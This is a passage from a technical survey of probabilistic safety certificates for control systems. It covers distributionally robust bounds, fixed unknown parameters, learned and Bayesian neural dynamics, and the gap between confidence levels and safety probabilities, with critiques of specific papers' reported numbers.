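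Chen and colleagues point out that their theory does not guarantee this success rate, because it assumes that the true distribution lies within the chosen radius of the sample distribution. That assumption was often false in this experiment. With one sample and a radius of 0.1, the true distribution lies outside the radius about 18 per cent of the time. With 40 samples, its average distance from the sample distribution is about 0.012, more than twice the radius of 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that robust design helps, but the formal guarantee rarely applied for the larger samples.

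Their second experiment used certificates. The state had to stay at or above −2 for 40 steps, and they report a proven safety probability of 0.9 for each of two radii. In simulation, the controller for the larger radius stayed safe in 99.3 per cent of runs and the one for the smaller radius in 91.8 per cent. However, the printed certificates don't satisfy the conditions, because B must be at least 1 at every unsafe state and the two printed functions are only about 0.63 and 0.66 just below −2. Rescaling them fixes this but lowers the proven probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.85, provided the condition on the worst expectation holds as claimed.

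These certificates are polynomials, and they apply to systems with polynomial dynamics. Chen and colleagues leave neural certificates to future work because the worst-case expectation makes the search harder.

### Unknown quantities that stay fixed

Sometimes the uncertain quantity is a constant that nobody has measured, such as a failure rate. Mallik and Žikelić treat such a parameter as an extra state component that never changes. They call this parameter flattening. The certificate becomes a function V(s, u) of the state s and the parameter u, and it must meet the usual conditions for every possible u. Any existing certificate theorem then applies to the enlarged system.

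A certificate that depends on the parameters as well as the state can prove more than a robust certificate for the same range of parameters. For example, a device has an internal switch that the factory sets to 0 or 1, and it starts in state a. With setting 0, it moves from a to b and stays there. With setting 1, it stays in a, but would move from b to the unsafe state. The device is safe with either setting, but a single function B(s) cannot prove this. Setting 0 requires B(b) ≤ B(a) and setting 1 requires B(b) ≥ 1, so B(a) must be at least 1 and the lower bound on the probability of safety is 0. A function that also depends on the setting can be 0 at a for both settings, 0 at b for setting 0, and 1 at b for setting 1, which proves that the device is safe with probability one.

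The proof is valid only if the parameter stays fixed. If someone can flip the switch while the device runs, the device moves to b with setting 0 and then fails with setting 1. A quantity that drifts with temperature or wear therefore needs a robust certificate or a model of the drift.

Mallik and Žikelić's method can also design the controller, but the design may depend on u, and a controller like that can be used only if u is measured. A controller that is already fixed avoids this problem. They tested their tool on three versions of a one-dimensional random walk with up to two unknown parameters. With the better of two solvers for each version, it settled 85 per cent of the parameter range within two and a half minutes, but for one version it could not settle 87.5 per cent within 15 minutes. These systems have polynomial dynamics and no neural network, so they are much simpler than the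 control tasks in UniQQ's experiments.

### Learned dynamics

The function f that describes the physics may be a neural network trained on data. Mazouz and colleagues compute certificates for a system whose next state is the output of such a network plus Gaussian noise. Their bound applies to the real machine only if the network predicts the machine's behavior correctly.

A limit on the prediction error can close this gap. Suppose that, for the same state and noise, the real next state is always within e of the predicted one, and that B has Lipschitz constant L_B. Then the real expected next value of B is at most L_B · e higher than the predicted one, so the lower bound on the probability of safety over T steps falls by at most L_B · e · T. For B = s⁸ with r = 0.8 and e = 0.001, the bound over five steps falls from 0.943 to 0.903.

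A worst-case certificate with a margin can still guarantee safety for unlimited time despite such errors. With r = 0.5, B(s) = |s| − 0.9 satisfies the step condition with a margin of 0.1, so the running example stays safe forever even if the model is wrong by up to 0.1 at every step. But the error must stay within that limit in every state the system can visit, and a small average error on test data does not establish that.

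A Bayesian neural network represents uncertainty about its weights with a probability distribution, called the posterior, which combines prior assumptions with the data. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) compute lower bounds on the probability that a system modelled by such a network reaches a goal safely within a fixed number of steps. They divide the states into cells and work backwards from the last step. They state that the bounds are valid for one specific posterior. The exact posterior is generally intractable and has to be approximated, so two approximation methods applied to the same data can lead to different guarantees.

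Their model also draws new weights at every time step. A real machine has one set of dynamics, so prediction errors tend to repeat in the same direction. In the running example with r = 0.8, the probability of failing within five steps from 0.2 is at most 0.000075 if each step has a new random error. If a single random error persists through all the steps, the probability is 0.078, about a thousand times as high. Drawing new weights at every step can therefore make a system look much safer than it is, because errors that would add up in the real machine partly cancel in the model.

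### A confidence level is not a safety probability

A certificate computed from samples often comes with two probabilities. Taheri's poster *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that an inverted pendulum is safe with probability at least 0.96, with a confidence of at least 99.76 per cent. The 0.96 refers to future runs of the pendulum, while the confidence refers to the data used to compute the certificate. If someone repeated the procedure many times with new samples, at most 0.24 per cent of the repetitions would produce a false claim.

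The difference matters when many machines use the same controller. If the claim is true, at most 40 of 1,000 pendulums fail on average. If the samples were misleading, the claim is false for all 1,000, and any number may fail. Repeated testing also weakens the confidence. A team that tests 100 unsafe controllers at 99 per cent confidence should expect to approve about one by mistake.

More data can raise the confidence without making the system safer. How much data this takes depends on the inequality used in the proof. In Taheri's formula, the number of noise samples is inversely proportional to the allowed chance of error, so reducing that chance from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 100 times as many samples. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes only about twice as many. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) uses Hoeffding's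 inequality to bound the probability that an estimated reach-avoid probability is off by more than a stated amount. An estimate of 0.97 that is accurate to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence would give a lower bound of 0.96 at that confidence.

The poster's numbers do not support its claim. It allows an error probability of 0.001, which would correspond to a confidence of 99.9 per cent, not 99.76. The printed settings also contradict one another. They require B to be at most 1 at the initial states and to fall by at least 2 on average at every safe state, so its average value one step after an initial state would have to be −1 or less. But they also require B never to be negative.

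A guarantee based on samples may depend on the radius of a set of distributions, as well as an allowed failure rate and an allowed chance of an unrepresentative sample. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) describes a safety filter with such a guarantee, a program that checks a controller's planned actions while the system runs. The filter simulates runs with errors from an estimated distribution, and counts a run as failed if its safety margin falls below a buffer proportional to the radius. If the Lipschitz constant that sets the size of the buffer is also estimated from data, that estimate has its own confidence level. More simulated runs reduce the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but evidence that the true distribution lies within the radius has to come from measurements of the real sensor.
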